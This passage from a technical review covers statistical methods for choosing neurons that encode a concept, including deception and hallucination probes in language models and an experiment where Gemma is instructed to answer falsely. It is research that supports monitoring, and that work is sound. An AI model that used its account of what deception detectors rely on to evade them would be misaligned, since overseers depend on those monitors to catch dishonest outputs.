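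3. A unit with a frequency of 0.8 is missing from 20% of the halves. Each split has two halves, so at most 40% of the splits have a half that misses the unit, and at least 60% select it on both. In general, this share is at least 2π − 1.
4. The expected share of splits that select a useless unit on both halves is at most (q/p)². By Markov's inequality, which limits how often a non-negative quantity can far exceed its mean, the share reaches 2π − 1 with a probability of at most (q/p)²/(2π − 1).
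5. Adding this up over at most p useless units gives the bound.

The first step depends on two assumptions. The selection method must be no worse than random guessing at avoiding useless units, which is easy to accept. The useless units must also be exchangeable, meaning roughly that swapping them would not change how likely the method is to select each one. Hidden units probably violate this, because a useless unit correlated with an informative one gets selected more often than other useless units. Meinshausen and Bühlmann acknowledge that exchangeability is not guaranteed for real data.

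They therefore tested the bound on two real genetic datasets, with simulated outcomes so that they knew which variables mattered. Across 72 settings with the bound set at 2.5 false selections, the actual number stayed close to 2.5. Stability selection found almost as many of the relevant variables as L1 with a cross-validated penalty, and far fewer irrelevant ones. In another test, they shuffled the values of all but six of 4,088 genes measured in 115 bacterial samples. The cross-validated L1 model included 14 shuffled genes. When they ranked genes by selection frequency instead, the top four were all unshuffled.

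Shah and Samworth (2011), in *Variable selection with error control*, remove the exchangeability assumption. They draw the halves in complementary pairs and limit the number of rarely selected variables that reach the final set, instead of the number of useless ones. In the example above, the bound is still 0.42, but it now applies to units that the method would pick on at most 0.5% of random half-size samples. Units that merely track text length can pass in either version, as they can in the permutation test.

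The bound also doesn't limit how many informative units the procedure misses. *Controlling false discoveries in high-dimensional situations* (2014) advises making q large enough to include every informative variable, but doubling q from 50 to 100 raises the bound from 0.42 to 1.67. Duplicate units can also cause the procedure to miss a signal. If five copies of the strongest signal in the data each appear in 20% of the runs, all five fall short of the cutoff and the final set omits that signal.

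### Equal accuracy with unequal stability

*Exploring stability-based voxel selection methods in MVPA using cognitive neuroimaging data* (Fan and Chou, 2016) compares several of these methods on the same two public brain-imaging datasets, each with six people. (MVPA, or multi-voxel pattern analysis, predicts what a person perceives from activity across many voxels.) The task in the StarPlus dataset was to tell from about 2,000 voxels whether a person was looking at a sentence or a picture. In the Haxby dataset, it was to tell from up to 675 voxels which of eight kinds of object the person saw.

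For each method, the researchers repeated the selection on 50 random subsets of the training data and kept the voxels selected most often. They did this for ten or twelve divisions into training and test data, then calculated the Jaccard index between the resulting sets. The table averages the results over the six people, using a cutoff of 0.6 for the two penalised methods, L1 and elastic net (the abstract refers to L1 and L2).

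| Method | StarPlus accuracy | Voxels | Jaccard | Haxby accuracy | Voxels | Jaccard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual information filter | 77% | 82 | 0.47 | 77% | 136 | 0.66 |
| Correlation filter | 72% | 1,615 | 0.86 | 76% | 255 | 0.76 |
| RFE | 78% | 115 | 0.33 | 79% | 213 | 0.67 |
| L1 | 77% | 7 | 0.65 | 63% | 59 | 0.59 |
| Elastic net | 78% | 12 | 0.61 | 44% | 188 | 0.65 |

On StarPlus, RFE and L1 are almost equally accurate, but the sets L1 selects agree much better across repetitions. For one person, L1 chose the same four voxels every time and reached 80% accuracy. RFE chose about 298 voxels, with a Jaccard index of 0.19 between repetitions, and reached 75%. On Haxby, L1's sets no longer agree better, and L1 is also much less accurate. Neither method is more stable in general, and accuracy is a poor predictor of which will be more stable on a given dataset.

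The correlation filter scores high on StarPlus mostly because it keeps so many voxels. For five of the six people, it kept between 1,660 and 2,211 voxels, nearly all of them. Two random selections of 1,900 voxels from 2,000 would have a Jaccard index of 0.90 on average. Correcting for chance also matters on Haxby, where the selected sets are large relative to the number of voxels. After correction, RFE and L1 both score roughly 0.7 at their average set sizes.

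Some of the differences in accuracy come from the classifier, because the filters and RFE used an SVM while the penalised methods used logistic regression. Fan and Chou found that the cutoff mattered more than Meinshausen and Bühlmann had suggested. Raising it from 0.6 to 0.9 lowered L1's average accuracy on Haxby from 63% to 45%.

### Stable units for detecting AI-written text

Blicharz and Grunwald (2026) made repeated selection part of the definition of their units in *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT*. They passed human and AI-written texts through BERT without changing its weights. At each of the 12 layers, they recorded the 768 residual dimensions for the marker that opens every text, which gave 9,216 candidate units. They ran the study separately for six text generators, including GPT-2 and GPT-4, with 7,500 texts for each.

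The researchers used an L1 probe to select units in 15 runs (five cross-validation folds with three random seeds) and kept the units selected in at least 12 of them. This left 45 to 62 units per generator, out of 91 to 146 selected at least once. The average Jaccard index between runs was 0.67 to 0.76, compared with a chance level of at most 0.005. Depending on the generator, a probe on the kept units was 86.5% to 97.2% accurate, compared with 90.5% to 98.8% for a probe on all 9,216 units.

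The small probe's accuracy was not measured on fully held-out data, because the researchers pooled selections from all the folds to decide which units to keep. With 6,000 training texts per run, the bias is probably small. The agreement between runs is weaker evidence than it looks, since any two runs shared about three-quarters or more of their training texts.

In a preliminary test, repeated selections agreed much more when each used more texts. With 500 texts and a penalty weak enough to keep about 50 to 60 units, the Jaccard index was only 0.10 to 0.21. With 7,500 texts and a stronger penalty that kept about 80 to 100 units, it was 0.68 to 0.75. Part of the increase is artificial because the larger draws share more of their texts. The texts apparently came from a pool of about 10,000, so two draws of 7,500 share about three-quarters of their texts, while two draws of 500 share about 5%.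 The low figures are therefore a better guide to results on new data, and 500 texts is close to the size of many deception datasets.

To test whether the selected units mattered, the researchers patched the activations of human-written texts, replacing the selected units' values with those from an AI-written text of the same genre, and gave the result to the probe that uses all 9,216 units. In one case, replacing 62 values raised the probe's estimated probability that a news article was AI-written from 0.7% to 65.4%. Across runs, patching the selected units changed only 1.1% to 8.2% of predictions, but this was 10 to 16 times as many as patching random sets of the same size. Patching human values into AI-written texts changed 0.65% to 5.7%, or 7 to 12 times as many as random sets.

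Blicharz and Grunwald edited saved activations and did not run the rest of BERT on them, so their experiment measures how heavily one linear classifier relies on units that another linear classifier selected. It would have been surprising if random units had done as well. They describe the result as evidence that the units play a causal role, but the experiment shows that role only in the probe.

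Replacing the selected units with their average values lowered the dense probe's accuracy by at most 0.11 percentage points for five generators and by 1.06 points for the sixth, Cohere. The researchers conclude that the remaining units carry much of the same information. A stable list of units can therefore be one of several that would work. If several units carry the same signal and one is slightly better than the others, L1 may choose it every time once there are enough texts, even though the others would work nearly as well.

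The researchers also compared L1 with a filter that kept units with a high individual AUROC. They concluded that the two methods chose largely different units, because the Jaccard index between the sets was 0.05 to 0.19. This holds for GPT-2, where the methods selected about 85 units each and shared roughly 15. But for GPT-4, the filter selected 491 units and L1 selected 74, so the index could not have exceeded 0.15. The reported 0.127 means that about 64 of L1's 74 units were also in the filter's set, as one would expect given that L1 discards duplicates.

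Changing the generator changed the selected units far more than changing the training texts did. The stable sets for GPT-2 and GPT-4 had no units in common, and the average Jaccard index between generators was 0.073. But when the researchers selected 91 to 125 units using four families of generators and tested them on a fifth, accuracy was still 76% to 94%.

### Naming a neuron by bootstrap

The same instability appears when researchers start from a neuron and look for the concept it represents. In *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025) draw 100 bootstrap resamples of the images used to name neurons in vision networks. They run an existing naming method on each resample and count how often it picks each concept. They then list concepts, starting with the most frequent, until the list accounts for at least 95 of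 the 100 runs. A neuron gets more than one name if no single concept accounts for that many.

In tests of two naming methods on three networks, a neuron's most frequent concept was chosen in 28% to 91% of runs on average, depending on the combination, and covering 90% of the runs took between 1.3 and 7.0 concepts. NetDissect produced both extremes, on different networks, so how far to trust a neuron's name depends on the network as well as the naming method.

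Yan and colleagues also prove a lower limit on the probability that the list contains the right concept. The proof assumes that the right concept is among the candidates and fits the neuron better than every other candidate by a fixed margin. That margin may be tiny when the candidates include near-synonyms. The limit depends heavily on the error rate of a single run. For a list that covers exactly 95 of 100 runs, the limit is above 99% if the error rate is 1%, but only about 44% if it is 5%. The formula treats the runs as independent, although they all reuse the same images, so the true probability could be lower than the limit.

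### A failed claim or the wrong object

Suppose a researcher finds ten deception units, repeats the selection on new texts, and gets ten others that predict equally well. One interpretation is that the claim about the first ten has failed, because nothing distinguishes them from many other equally predictive units. The other is that the network represents deception consistently, but in a cluster of correlated units or in a subspace (a small set of directions, each of which may combine many units), and the method selects a different sample of it each time.

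Unit-level overlap can't distinguish these readings. If there are ten signals with five interchangeable copies each, and every run picks one copy of each signal at random, two runs share two units on average. Their Jaccard index is about 0.11, although both runs found all ten signals.

A better test, based on a suggestion by Meinshausen and Bühlmann, is to count how often the selection includes at least one of a set of related variables. The researcher first groups units whose activations are correlated, using separate texts and no labels, and then computes the selection frequency of each group. In the example, every unit would have a frequency of 20% and every group 100%. These group frequencies need a correction for group size, because larger groups are more likely to be selected by chance. A method that selects 50 of 10,000 units at random will include at least one unit from a given group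 of five about 2.5% of the time, but from a group of 500 about 92% of the time.

Correlation between pairs of units can miss a subspace, because a unit may be predictable from a combination of others without resembling any one of them. Comparing the probes' weights doesn't help either, because two probes that use entirely different units have weight vectors at right angles even when they detect the same thing. Their scores on new texts are more informative if compared within each class. Any two good deception probes will score deceptive answers higher than honest ones, so their scores will be correlated over the whole dataset. If they also rank the deceptive answers in a similar order, they probably detect a common signal. If they don't, one may depend on an answer's length and the other on its topic, for example.

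Collecting more texts helps to separate near-ties from true duplicates. If the same units are selected more consistently as the dataset grows, and not just because the resamples share more texts, the earlier disagreement came from small samples and a claim about particular units may still be possible. If the units keep changing while the groups and the within-class scores agree, the researcher should describe the group or subspace instead of listing neurons. If the groups and scores keep changing too, the repeated selections support neither kind of claim.

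## Tests on held-out data and against random sets of units

Even when nested cross-validation has removed selection bias, a high held-out score may come from well-chosen units, a powerful probe, or a signal so widespread that almost any units would give one. To distinguish these explanations, a researcher has to vary the units and the probe separately and compare the scores.

### Separating the ranking from the probe

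Researchers often judged a ranking of neurons with the same probe that had produced it. Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, objected that a good probe can do well with a badly ranked set, and a poor probe can do badly with a good one. They tested this with three rankings of the 768 dimensions in a layer of multilingual BERT:

- The linear ranking uses the weights of a linear probe, as Dalvi and colleagues did.
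- The Gaussian ranking comes from a probe that fits a bell-shaped distribution to the activations for each label. It adds one unit at a time, always the one that most improves the probe's predictions.
- The mean-difference ranking needs no probe.

They tested every ranking with both the linear and the Gaussian probe. They also tried each ranking in reverse, with the supposedly worst units first, and added a random order. This made seven orders and 14 combinations of order and probe, which they compared in 156 settings that differed in language, layer and grammatical attribute, such as tense or gender.

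In almost half of the settings, every ranking beat the random order, and the random order beat every reversed ranking. In the rest, the choice of probe could matter more than the ranking. With large enough sets, the Gaussian probe sometimes did better with random units, or even units from a reversed ranking, than the linear probe did with its own top units. In other settings the Gaussian probe failed, occasionally scoring below a rule that always guesses the most common label, and the linear probe beat it even when the linear probe used random or reversed units. If each ranking had been tested only with its own probe, these differences between probes would have looked like differences between rankings.

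Comparisons that keep the probe fixed are more informative. In most settings, each probe did best with a ranking in its normal order, worse with random units and worst with the reversed ranking, so all three methods tend to put informative units first. The linear probe did better with the Gaussian ranking than with its own for small sets of units, but not for large ones. The L1 ranking in the Pythia study was also weak for very small sets. The mean-difference ranking usually did worse than the other two in these tests, although it did best when Antverg and Belinkov changed the units inside the model.

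### Control tasks

Antverg and Belinkov attribute part of the Gaussian probe's success to memorisation. Many words in a part-of-speech task are pronouns, articles and similar words, each of which nearly always has the same label. A probe that can recognise the word can therefore remember its label, even if the activations contain no grammatical information.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes*, introduced control tasks to measure how much a probe can gain in this way. The researcher draws a random part of speech for each word in the vocabulary and gives that label to every occurrence of the word, in both the training and the test data. "Cat" might always count as a verb. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) specifies that the random labels follow the frequencies of the real ones. The researcher then trains the same kind of probe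 on the arbitrary labels and computes

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

Hewitt and Liang found that a small nonlinear probe on ELMo, an older language model, labelled 97.3% of words correctly on the real task and 92.8% on the control task, a selectivity of only 4.5 points. Linear probes were more selective at similar accuracy. Selectivity can also change which layer looks best, since probes on ELMo's first layer were slightly more accurate than probes on its second but much less selective.

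Using fewer units can also improve selectivity. In the BERT study that kept 500 of 9,984 neurons, selectivity rose from about 14 points to 32.

One of the two main objections to control tasks, made in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020), is that they remove ambiguity. "Love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but has only one label in a control task, so the control task is much simpler than the real one. The best possible control probe memorises the label of each training word and predicts the most common label for new words. If 10% of the test words are new and that prediction is wrong for 80% of them, the probe's accuracy is 1 − 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.92.

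The other objection is that the control score also depends on the network. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) replaced the trained language model with one whose weights were random, and control accuracy dropped substantially for all three probing methods. If a network clearly represents word identity, the control task becomes easier and selectivity falls, even if the network represents grammar just as clearly.

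Control tasks are harder to apply to deception because they require something that recurs in both the training and the test data. If each question appears only once in a dataset, no probe can predict a random label for a new question, so the control accuracy is about 50% and subtracting it adds no information. If paraphrases of a question appear on both sides of the split, giving them all the same random label would show how much a probe gains by recognising the question. Nested cross-validation should keep paraphrases on the same side of the split, which prevents that gain.

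Barez and colleagues interpret high selectivity as a sign that the representation encodes the property. But high selectivity can't show that a particular set of units encodes it, since other sets of the same size may be equally selective.

### Agreement between ranking methods

No one has a list of the correct neurons for a concept, so *Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models* scores ranking methods by how much they agree with one another. It ranks neurons in three models, including BERT, with six methods: mean difference, L1, L2, elastic net, the Gaussian method and IoU. IoU measures how much the words that strongly activate a neuron overlap with the words that belong to the concept.

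Their simpler measure, average overlap, is the mean Jaccard index between a method's top neurons and those of each other method. A second measure, NeuronVote, pools the methods' rankings by summing each neuron's positions, then compares a method's top neurons with the top neurons in the pooled ranking. Mean difference ranked first on both measures for parts of speech in BERT. The table compares average overlap with the accuracy of a linear classifier trained on each method's neurons. Chance accuracy is 0.5.

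| Method | Accuracy, 30 neurons | Accuracy, 100 neurons | Average overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.269 |
| L1 | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.240 |
| L2 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.177 |
| IoU | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.156 |
| Random neurons | 0.81 | 0.92 | 0.021 |

Accuracy barely separates mean difference from random neurons at 100 units, while overlap separates them clearly. The overlap shows that the methods respond to something in the data, but not that the neurons they agree on are the right ones. L2 has the highest accuracy but agrees less with the other methods than L1 does, and neither measure is enough to determine which of the two is better. The researchers suspect that accuracy favours methods that resemble the classifier used for testing, which would help L2.

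The agreement score has a similar bias. The researchers acknowledge that methods with nearly identical rankings can form a "lobby" and lower the score of any method that differs. The closely related elastic-net and L1 rankings shared up to 64% of their top neurons, so each raises the other's score. The mean-difference ranking shared up to 66% of its top neurons with elastic net, and this agreement is stronger evidence because the mean-difference method uses no classifier.

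Even methods that work very differently use the same activations and labels, so all six may agree on neurons that track answer length instead of deception. Disagreement is equally hard to interpret, because two methods may choose different neurons that carry the same signal. In BERT, the NeuronVote score for elastic net fell from 0.544 at layer 6 to 0.391 at the last layer, where the researchers believe neurons are highly correlated.

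### Random sets and hallucination

Random sets test more directly whether the choice of units matters. Derogar Odolou, Nazari and Salehi (2026) used them in *NeuroActiSep*, a study of hallucination, here meaning factually wrong answers. They recorded the activations of MLP neurons at the last token of the prompt, before the model began its answer, in three open models (Mistral, Qwen and Llama) with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

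The NeuroActiSep score is a variant of the mean difference:

R<sub>j</sub> = |mean of δ<sub>j</sub> over wrong answers − mean of δ<sub>j</sub> over right answers| × ‖w<sub>j</sub>‖

In these models, a neuron's activation is the product of two numbers, one of which first passes through a nonlinear function. δ<sub>j</sub> is the activation minus that number's value before the function is applied. ‖w<sub>j</sub>‖ is the length of the vector through which the neuron writes to the residual stream, so neurons with a larger effect on the stream rank higher.

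The researchers ranked neurons on 8,000 prompts per model from CounterFact, a collection of simple facts. They kept paraphrases of a fact in the same fold and redid the ranking inside each of three folds. Each selected set had as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions, which is 4,096 for Llama. For comparison, they drew 50 random sets of that size from all layers. The figures are AUROC on held-out folds.

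| Units | Mistral | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest-scoring neurons | 0.825 | 0.738 | 0.753 |
| Random neurons, average | 0.829 | 0.753 | 0.768 |
| Lowest-scoring neurons | 0.507 | 0.515 | 0.520 |
| Low-scoring neurons with high variance | 0.600 | 0.577 | 0.568 |
| Final residual stream | 0.797 | 0.727 | 0.736 |

In all three models, the average random set did better than the highest-scoring neurons, by two to five times the standard deviation among random sets. Without the random sets, the selection would have looked clearly successful, because the highest-scoring neurons beat the whole final residual stream and the lowest-scoring ones were close to guessing. The lowest-scoring neurons are a poor baseline because the researchers picked them for having almost no difference between the classes, so they don't represent the rest of the network.

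Random sets probably did so well because the neurons NeuroActiSep selects are redundant. Like other filter methods, it scores each neuron separately, so it keeps duplicates. Most of the neurons it selected came from the upper layers, where the researchers suspect that many carry overlapping information. A random set of thousands of neurons is more varied.

### Smaller sets, matched by layer

The choice of units matters more when fewer are used. Derogar Odolou and colleagues combined the folds into a single ranking for each model and tested its top 4, 8, 16, 32, 64, 128 and 256 neurons on two other sets of questions. They trained new probes on the new questions but kept the same neurons. For each size they drew 250 random sets, each with the same number of neurons from every layer as the selected set. Some layers contain more of the signal than others, so without this matching the selected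 set might outperform the random sets only because it came from better layers.

On TriviaQA, a large set of general-knowledge questions, the selected neurons beat the random average in every model at every set size, though the lead shrank as the sets grew. On TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions, they beat the random average in sets of up to 64 neurons in Mistral and, by a small margin, up to 128 in Llama. In Qwen, they never beat it but mostly stayed within one standard deviation of it.

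The difference between the datasets has at least two possible reasons. CounterFact and TriviaQA mainly test whether a model can recall a fact, while a model may get a TruthfulQA question wrong by repeating a popular belief. The neurons may therefore suit one kind of error better than the other. TruthfulQA is also much smaller, which makes small differences hard to detect. It has about 800 labelled answers per model, while TriviaQA has more than 9,600 for training and a similar number for testing.

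Scoring above the random average is weak evidence for the selected set, since roughly half of all random sets do so too. A better measure is the share of random sets that score at least as high as the selected one. If m of 250 random sets do, the p-value is (m + 1)/251, as in a permutation test.

The linear probes may also have favoured the selected neurons. The researchers did not standardise the probes' inputs, so the probes' penalty favours neurons with large activations, which also tend to get higher NeuroActiSep scores. Repeating the comparison with standardised activations would show how much of the selected neurons' lead is due to this.

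On TriviaQA, a linear probe on 16 selected neurons beat a linear probe on the final residual stream, which scored 0.762, 0.720 and 0.749 in Mistral, Qwen and Llama. But a nonlinear probe on the same stream, with standardised inputs, reached 0.826, 0.839 and 0.820. The stream evidently contained far more information than the linear probe extracted, which made that probe a weak baseline for the 16 neurons.

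Derogar Odolou and colleagues conclude that using the selected neurons is an efficient way to build a small detector, but that other neurons also carry information about hallucination. The results from the random sets support both conclusions.

### How much score a small set keeps

A small set of units may also keep most of the full set's score. In *Agent Safety from Within*, Jiao and Anderson (2026) trained probes to detect unsafe behaviour in agent trajectories, records of a model's messages, its calls to software tools and the results. They selected dimensions layer by layer with L1 probes, the method used in *SPIN*, and varied how many they kept. They measured performance by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the safe and unsafe classes.

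A probe using 2.0% of the dimensions in Qwen3-4B scored 1.3 points out of 100 below the best setting, and one using 2.3% in Llama-3.1-8B scored 1.4 points below. Probes using every dimension scored 0.7 and 0.9 points below the best setting, so the small sets trailed the full ones by only about half a point. For comparison, the 95% confidence interval for the main multi-layer detector extends about 1.7 points either way.

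Two per cent may still be a lot of units. Qwen3-4B has 36 layers of 2,560 dimensions, so 2% is about 1,800, and random sets in NeuroActiSep were already competitive at a few hundred. Jiao and Anderson compared their sets with all dimensions, which shows that about 98% of the dimensions are unnecessary for detection, but not that the selected 2% detect concepts better than a random 2% would.

They also broke down one linear probe's scores by dimension. In pairs of trajectories that differed only in the description of a tool, 23 dimensions accounted for half of the difference in score between the unsafe and safe versions. For pairs that differed in harmful content, 16 did. The two groups of dimensions overlapped little. These small counts can understate how many dimensions affect the score, because positive and negative contributions cancel. If the positive contributions total 50 and the negative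 ones −40, the difference is 10, so a few dimensions that together contribute 5 account for half of it.

### Raw units and SAE features

Researchers can also select a small set from sparse autoencoder features. In *Toward Faithful Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Sparse Autoencoders*, Xiong, He and colleagues (2025) used these features to detect answers that contradict or go beyond the documents a model was given. They took each feature's highest value over the answer's tokens, ranked the features by mutual information, and gave the best ones to a classifier that learns a separate curve for each feature.

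As the number of features was cut from 1,024 to one, performance fell much more slowly with the highest-ranked features than with random ones. Both selections started from the same 1,024 features, so their performance had to match at that size. This does not explain the narrowing gap in NeuroActiSep, where the largest random sets contained only 256 of several hundred thousand neurons.

On answers written by Llama2-7B in one benchmark, the SAE detector had an AUROC of 0.841. SEP and SAPLMA, two earlier detectors that use the model's raw hidden states, scored 0.714 and 0.711. Both differ from the SAE detector in their classifiers and in how they summarise an answer's tokens, so the gap does not measure the advantage of SAE features over raw dimensions. Measuring that advantage would require using the same layer, tokens and classifier for both.

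Even with equal numbers, a probe on ten SAE features uses more of the network than a probe on ten raw dimensions. An SAE computes each feature as a weighted sum of all the raw dimensions in a layer, followed by an activation function that sets most values to zero. Xiong and colleagues got better results from the weighted sums alone, before the activation function. On one dataset, balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on the two classes) was 0.687 with the sums and 0.564 after the function. Much of the useful signal was thus available as linear combinations of raw dimensions. If ten SAE features beat ten raw units, the concept may lie along directions that mix many units, which would count against any claim that individual units encode it.

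### Which comparison supports which claim

| The selected set is compared with | A good result supports | It leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| All units | These units are enough to predict the concept about as well as the whole set | Whether most other sets of this size would do as well |
| Random sets of the same size from the same layers | These units predict better than typical units in those layers | Whether many other sets do equally well |
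| The next-best set, chosen after removing these units | These units carry something that the remaining units do not replace | Whether the network uses them |

A selected set can outperform every random set it is compared with even if a huge number of other sets are just as good. Suppose one in every thousand sets of 16 neurons is as good as the selected one. Then 250 random draws have a 78% chance of including none of these sets. Yet Llama-3-8B has about 459,000 MLP neurons, so roughly 10⁷⁴ sets would be as good as the selected one.

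In the next-best comparison, the researcher searches for other units that predict the concept as well as the selected ones. The researcher removes the selected units, repeats the entire selection on the training data, and tests the new set on the same held-out texts. Suppose the selected set has an AUROC of 0.80, random sets average 0.70, and the next-best set reaches 0.79. The selection method clearly works, but the claim that these units rather than others carry the concept fails. Antverg and Belinkov's reversed rankings and the lowest-scoring neurons in NeuroActiSep can't replace this comparison, because both start with the units least likely to perform as well as the selected ones.

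If the next-best set does equally well, it may consist of near-duplicates of the first. The researcher can check by removing each selected unit together with its whole group of correlated units, then selecting again. A large drop in the score would support a claim about the groups. If the score stays about the same, the information is spread more widely, and the selected units are a convenient sample of the units that carry it.

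## Tests that change the selected units inside the network

Held-out scores can't show whether the network uses the selected units. To find out, researchers change the units' activations while the network processes a text and measure how its output changes.

### Units that the network never reads

A unit affects the output only through the weights that later layers apply to it, and a probe doesn't use those weights. Suppose units A and B both equal a concept's value, +1 or −1, plus random noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 in A and 0.5 in B. The next layer gives A a weight of 0 and B a weight of 1. A probe would give A about six times B's weight because A is less noisy, and RFE would drop B first. But setting A to zero doesn't change the output, while setting B to zero removes the concept from the rest of the computation.

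Units like A can arise in several ways. A signal can remain in a residual dimension after the last layer that uses it. An MLP neuron can write to the residual stream in a direction that has little effect on later layers. The network may also use the unit for another purpose. For example, a unit that registers an instruction to lie might affect the tone of the answer but not its content.

### Ways to change a unit

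Every intervention runs the network up to the selected units' layer, replaces those units' activations, and runs the remaining layers on the new values. The interventions differ in the replacement values they use.

| Intervention | New activation |
|---|---|
| Zero ablation | Zero |
| Mean ablation | The unit's average over a set of texts |
| Resampled ablation | The unit's value on another text, drawn at random |
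| Scaling | The current value times a constant, such as 0.5 or 2 |
| Patching | The unit's value on a chosen text, usually one that differs only in the concept |

Zero ablation is the simplest method, but zero has no special meaning for many units. If a unit's activation is usually near 5, setting it to zero gives the later layers a value they rarely receive. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) prefers mean and resampled ablation because they keep the network closer to its usual activations. Both methods also remove only the information that varies between the texts. If every text is a factual question, for example, mean ablation keeps what all the questions share.

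*The Hydra Effect* (2023) points out that mean and resampled ablation can still give different results. If a unit's activation is 0 on half the texts and 4 on the rest, mean ablation sets it to 2, a value it never takes. Resampled ablation sets it to 0 or 4, and the researcher averages the effects over many draws.

The values that replace a unit's activations can greatly affect how much damage an ablation does. In *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024) ablated a random half of the attention neurons in the language model Mistral 7B. Its next-token accuracy fell from 60% to 48% with zero ablation and to 50% with mean ablation. It fell to between 18% and 27% with resampling, which uses values from unrelated inputs, such as strings of random characters. The researchers say ablation does damage both by removing the neurons' information and by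 adding noise when the new values are unusual. All these ablations removed the same information, so the extra damage from resampling was presumably due to noise.

Patching usually starts from a matched pair of texts, such as "The parents" and "The parent", which take different verbs. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) describes copying the selected activations in two directions. Copying them from the singular text into the plural one shows whether the model stops producing the plural verb. Copying them from the plural text into the singular one shows whether those units are enough to produce it. The two results can disagree if two units duplicate each other, because replacing one leaves the plural verb intact, but copying one into the singular text is enough to produce it.

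Antverg and Belinkov found a large difference between removing information and replacing it. In multilingual BERT, they could usually zero about 400 of the 768 dimensions at layer 2 without affecting the predicted words. They then tried moving each selected unit towards its average for another label:

new x<sub>j</sub> = x<sub>j</sub> + α<sub>j</sub>(q′<sub>j</sub> − q<sub>j</sub>)

where q<sub>j</sub> is the unit's average for the word's current label, q′<sub>j</sub> its average for the other label, and α<sub>j</sub> a step size that is larger for higher-ranked units. For grammatical gender in Spanish, zeroing 50 units at layer 2 caused errors on 1% of words. Moving the same 50 units caused errors on 49%, and on 37% the model predicted the right word in the wrong gender.

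Modifying the units with the highest probing accuracy did not change the network's output the most. For English tense at the same layer, modifying 30 units from the mean-difference ranking changed the tense of 38% of words. With the linear probe's ranking, it took 60 units to get about the same effect, and modifying 150 units from the Gaussian ranking changed the tense of only 26%.

### Controls

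Disturbing any set of units might change the output, so these tests also need random sets, matched by layer, for comparison. The units should also be selected using different texts from those in the test. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) goes further by selecting 0.1% of neurons on one task and patching them during another. It leaves out tests on the original task because an effect there would be trivial.

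Random sets of equal size may still disturb the network less. Setting a single unit from 10 to zero moves the activations as far as setting 100 units from 1 to zero. A common measure is the relative length of the change:

d = ‖h′ − h‖ / ‖h‖

where h is the vector of activations before the intervention and h′ the vector after it. The random sets should have a similar d to the selected one. This is a weakness in Antverg and Belinkov's comparison. They moved each unit in proportion to the difference between its class averages, so the lowest-ranked units hardly moved, and it is unsurprising that they had no effect. Their top-ranked unit moved by eight times that difference, probably well outside its normal range.

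General ability needs a separate check, and researchers often use perplexity on ordinary text. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between. If it rises sharply, the model may have stopped lying only because it can no longer write sentences. It also helps to count errors of the expected kind, as Antverg and Belinkov did with words that changed only in gender.

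Results can also depend on the output measure and the set of reference texts, as *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) notes in reviewing earlier work. An effect is more convincing if it appears with both mean ablation and patching than if it appears with only one.

### Selective units in image networks

In *Much Easier Said Than Done*, Hayne, Suresh and colleagues (2022) compared probing with ablation in the image classifiers AlexNet, VGG16, MobileNetV2 and ResNet101. For each class, such as "bookcase", they gave every unit two scores. Selectivity was the difference between the unit's average activation on that class and on others, and magnitude was its average activation on all images. They divided each layer's units into 16 equal-sized groups, one for each combination of four levels of selectivity and four of magnitude.

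They then trained a linear probe on each group and, separately, set the whole group to zero. They measured the damage from zeroing by counting how many places the correct class fell in the network's ranking.

Probes did best with the most selective units, including those that were more active on other classes than on the target. But zeroing the units that favoured other classes did not affect recognition of the target, probably because those units have low activations on images of the target. In AlexNet and VGG16, almost all the serious damage came from zeroing the group of units that were both the most selective and the most active. Zeroing that group in one AlexNet layer lowered the rank of "bookcase" by nearly 300 places. The researchers report a weak relation between the units that probes identify and those that ablation identifies, and conclude that selectivity and activation magnitude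 together predict damage better than selectivity alone.

Activation magnitude may predict damage partly because zeroing a more active unit disturbs the network more. The study matched the groups by number of units, not by the size of this disturbance. In AlexNet and VGG16, zeroing very active units with low selectivity did much less harm, so the size of the disturbance can't be the whole explanation. It fits MobileNetV2 better, where very active units mattered more generally.

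### A truth probe split into its components

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, ran a similar comparison on instructed deception. They gave Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, an open language model, factual statements and told it to answer "True" or "False" incorrectly. They read the residual stream at layer 20 on the last prompt token. Their probe was a direction w, taken from earlier research, that separates true statements from false ones. It had an AUROC of 0.98 on these activations.

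They split the probe's score with a sparse autoencoder, which approximates the activations as a sum of 16,384 learned directions d<sub>i</sub>, each multiplied by a feature activation f<sub>i</sub>. The score is then approximately

w·h ≈ Σ<sub>i</sub> f<sub>i</sub>(w·d<sub>i</sub>)

The researchers ranked the features by the size of w·d<sub>i</sub>, which measures how closely a feature's direction aligns with the probe. They also ranked them by the gradient of the model's output, which measures how much a small change in f<sub>i</sub> would change the difference between the logits for "True" and "False". The two top-100 lists shared only 12 features, though chance would give fewer than one.

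To remove a set of features, they subtracted each f<sub>i</sub>d<sub>i</sub> from the residual stream and let the remaining layers run. The table shows how often this flipped the answer and how far it shifted the probe's score, relative to the score's original size. Each set had 16 features, and the figures are averages over five runs of 600 statements.

| Features removed | Answers flipped | Shift in probe score |
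|---|---|---|
| Chosen by contribution to the probe's score | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| High in both rankings | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Most aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Highest gradient | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.00 |

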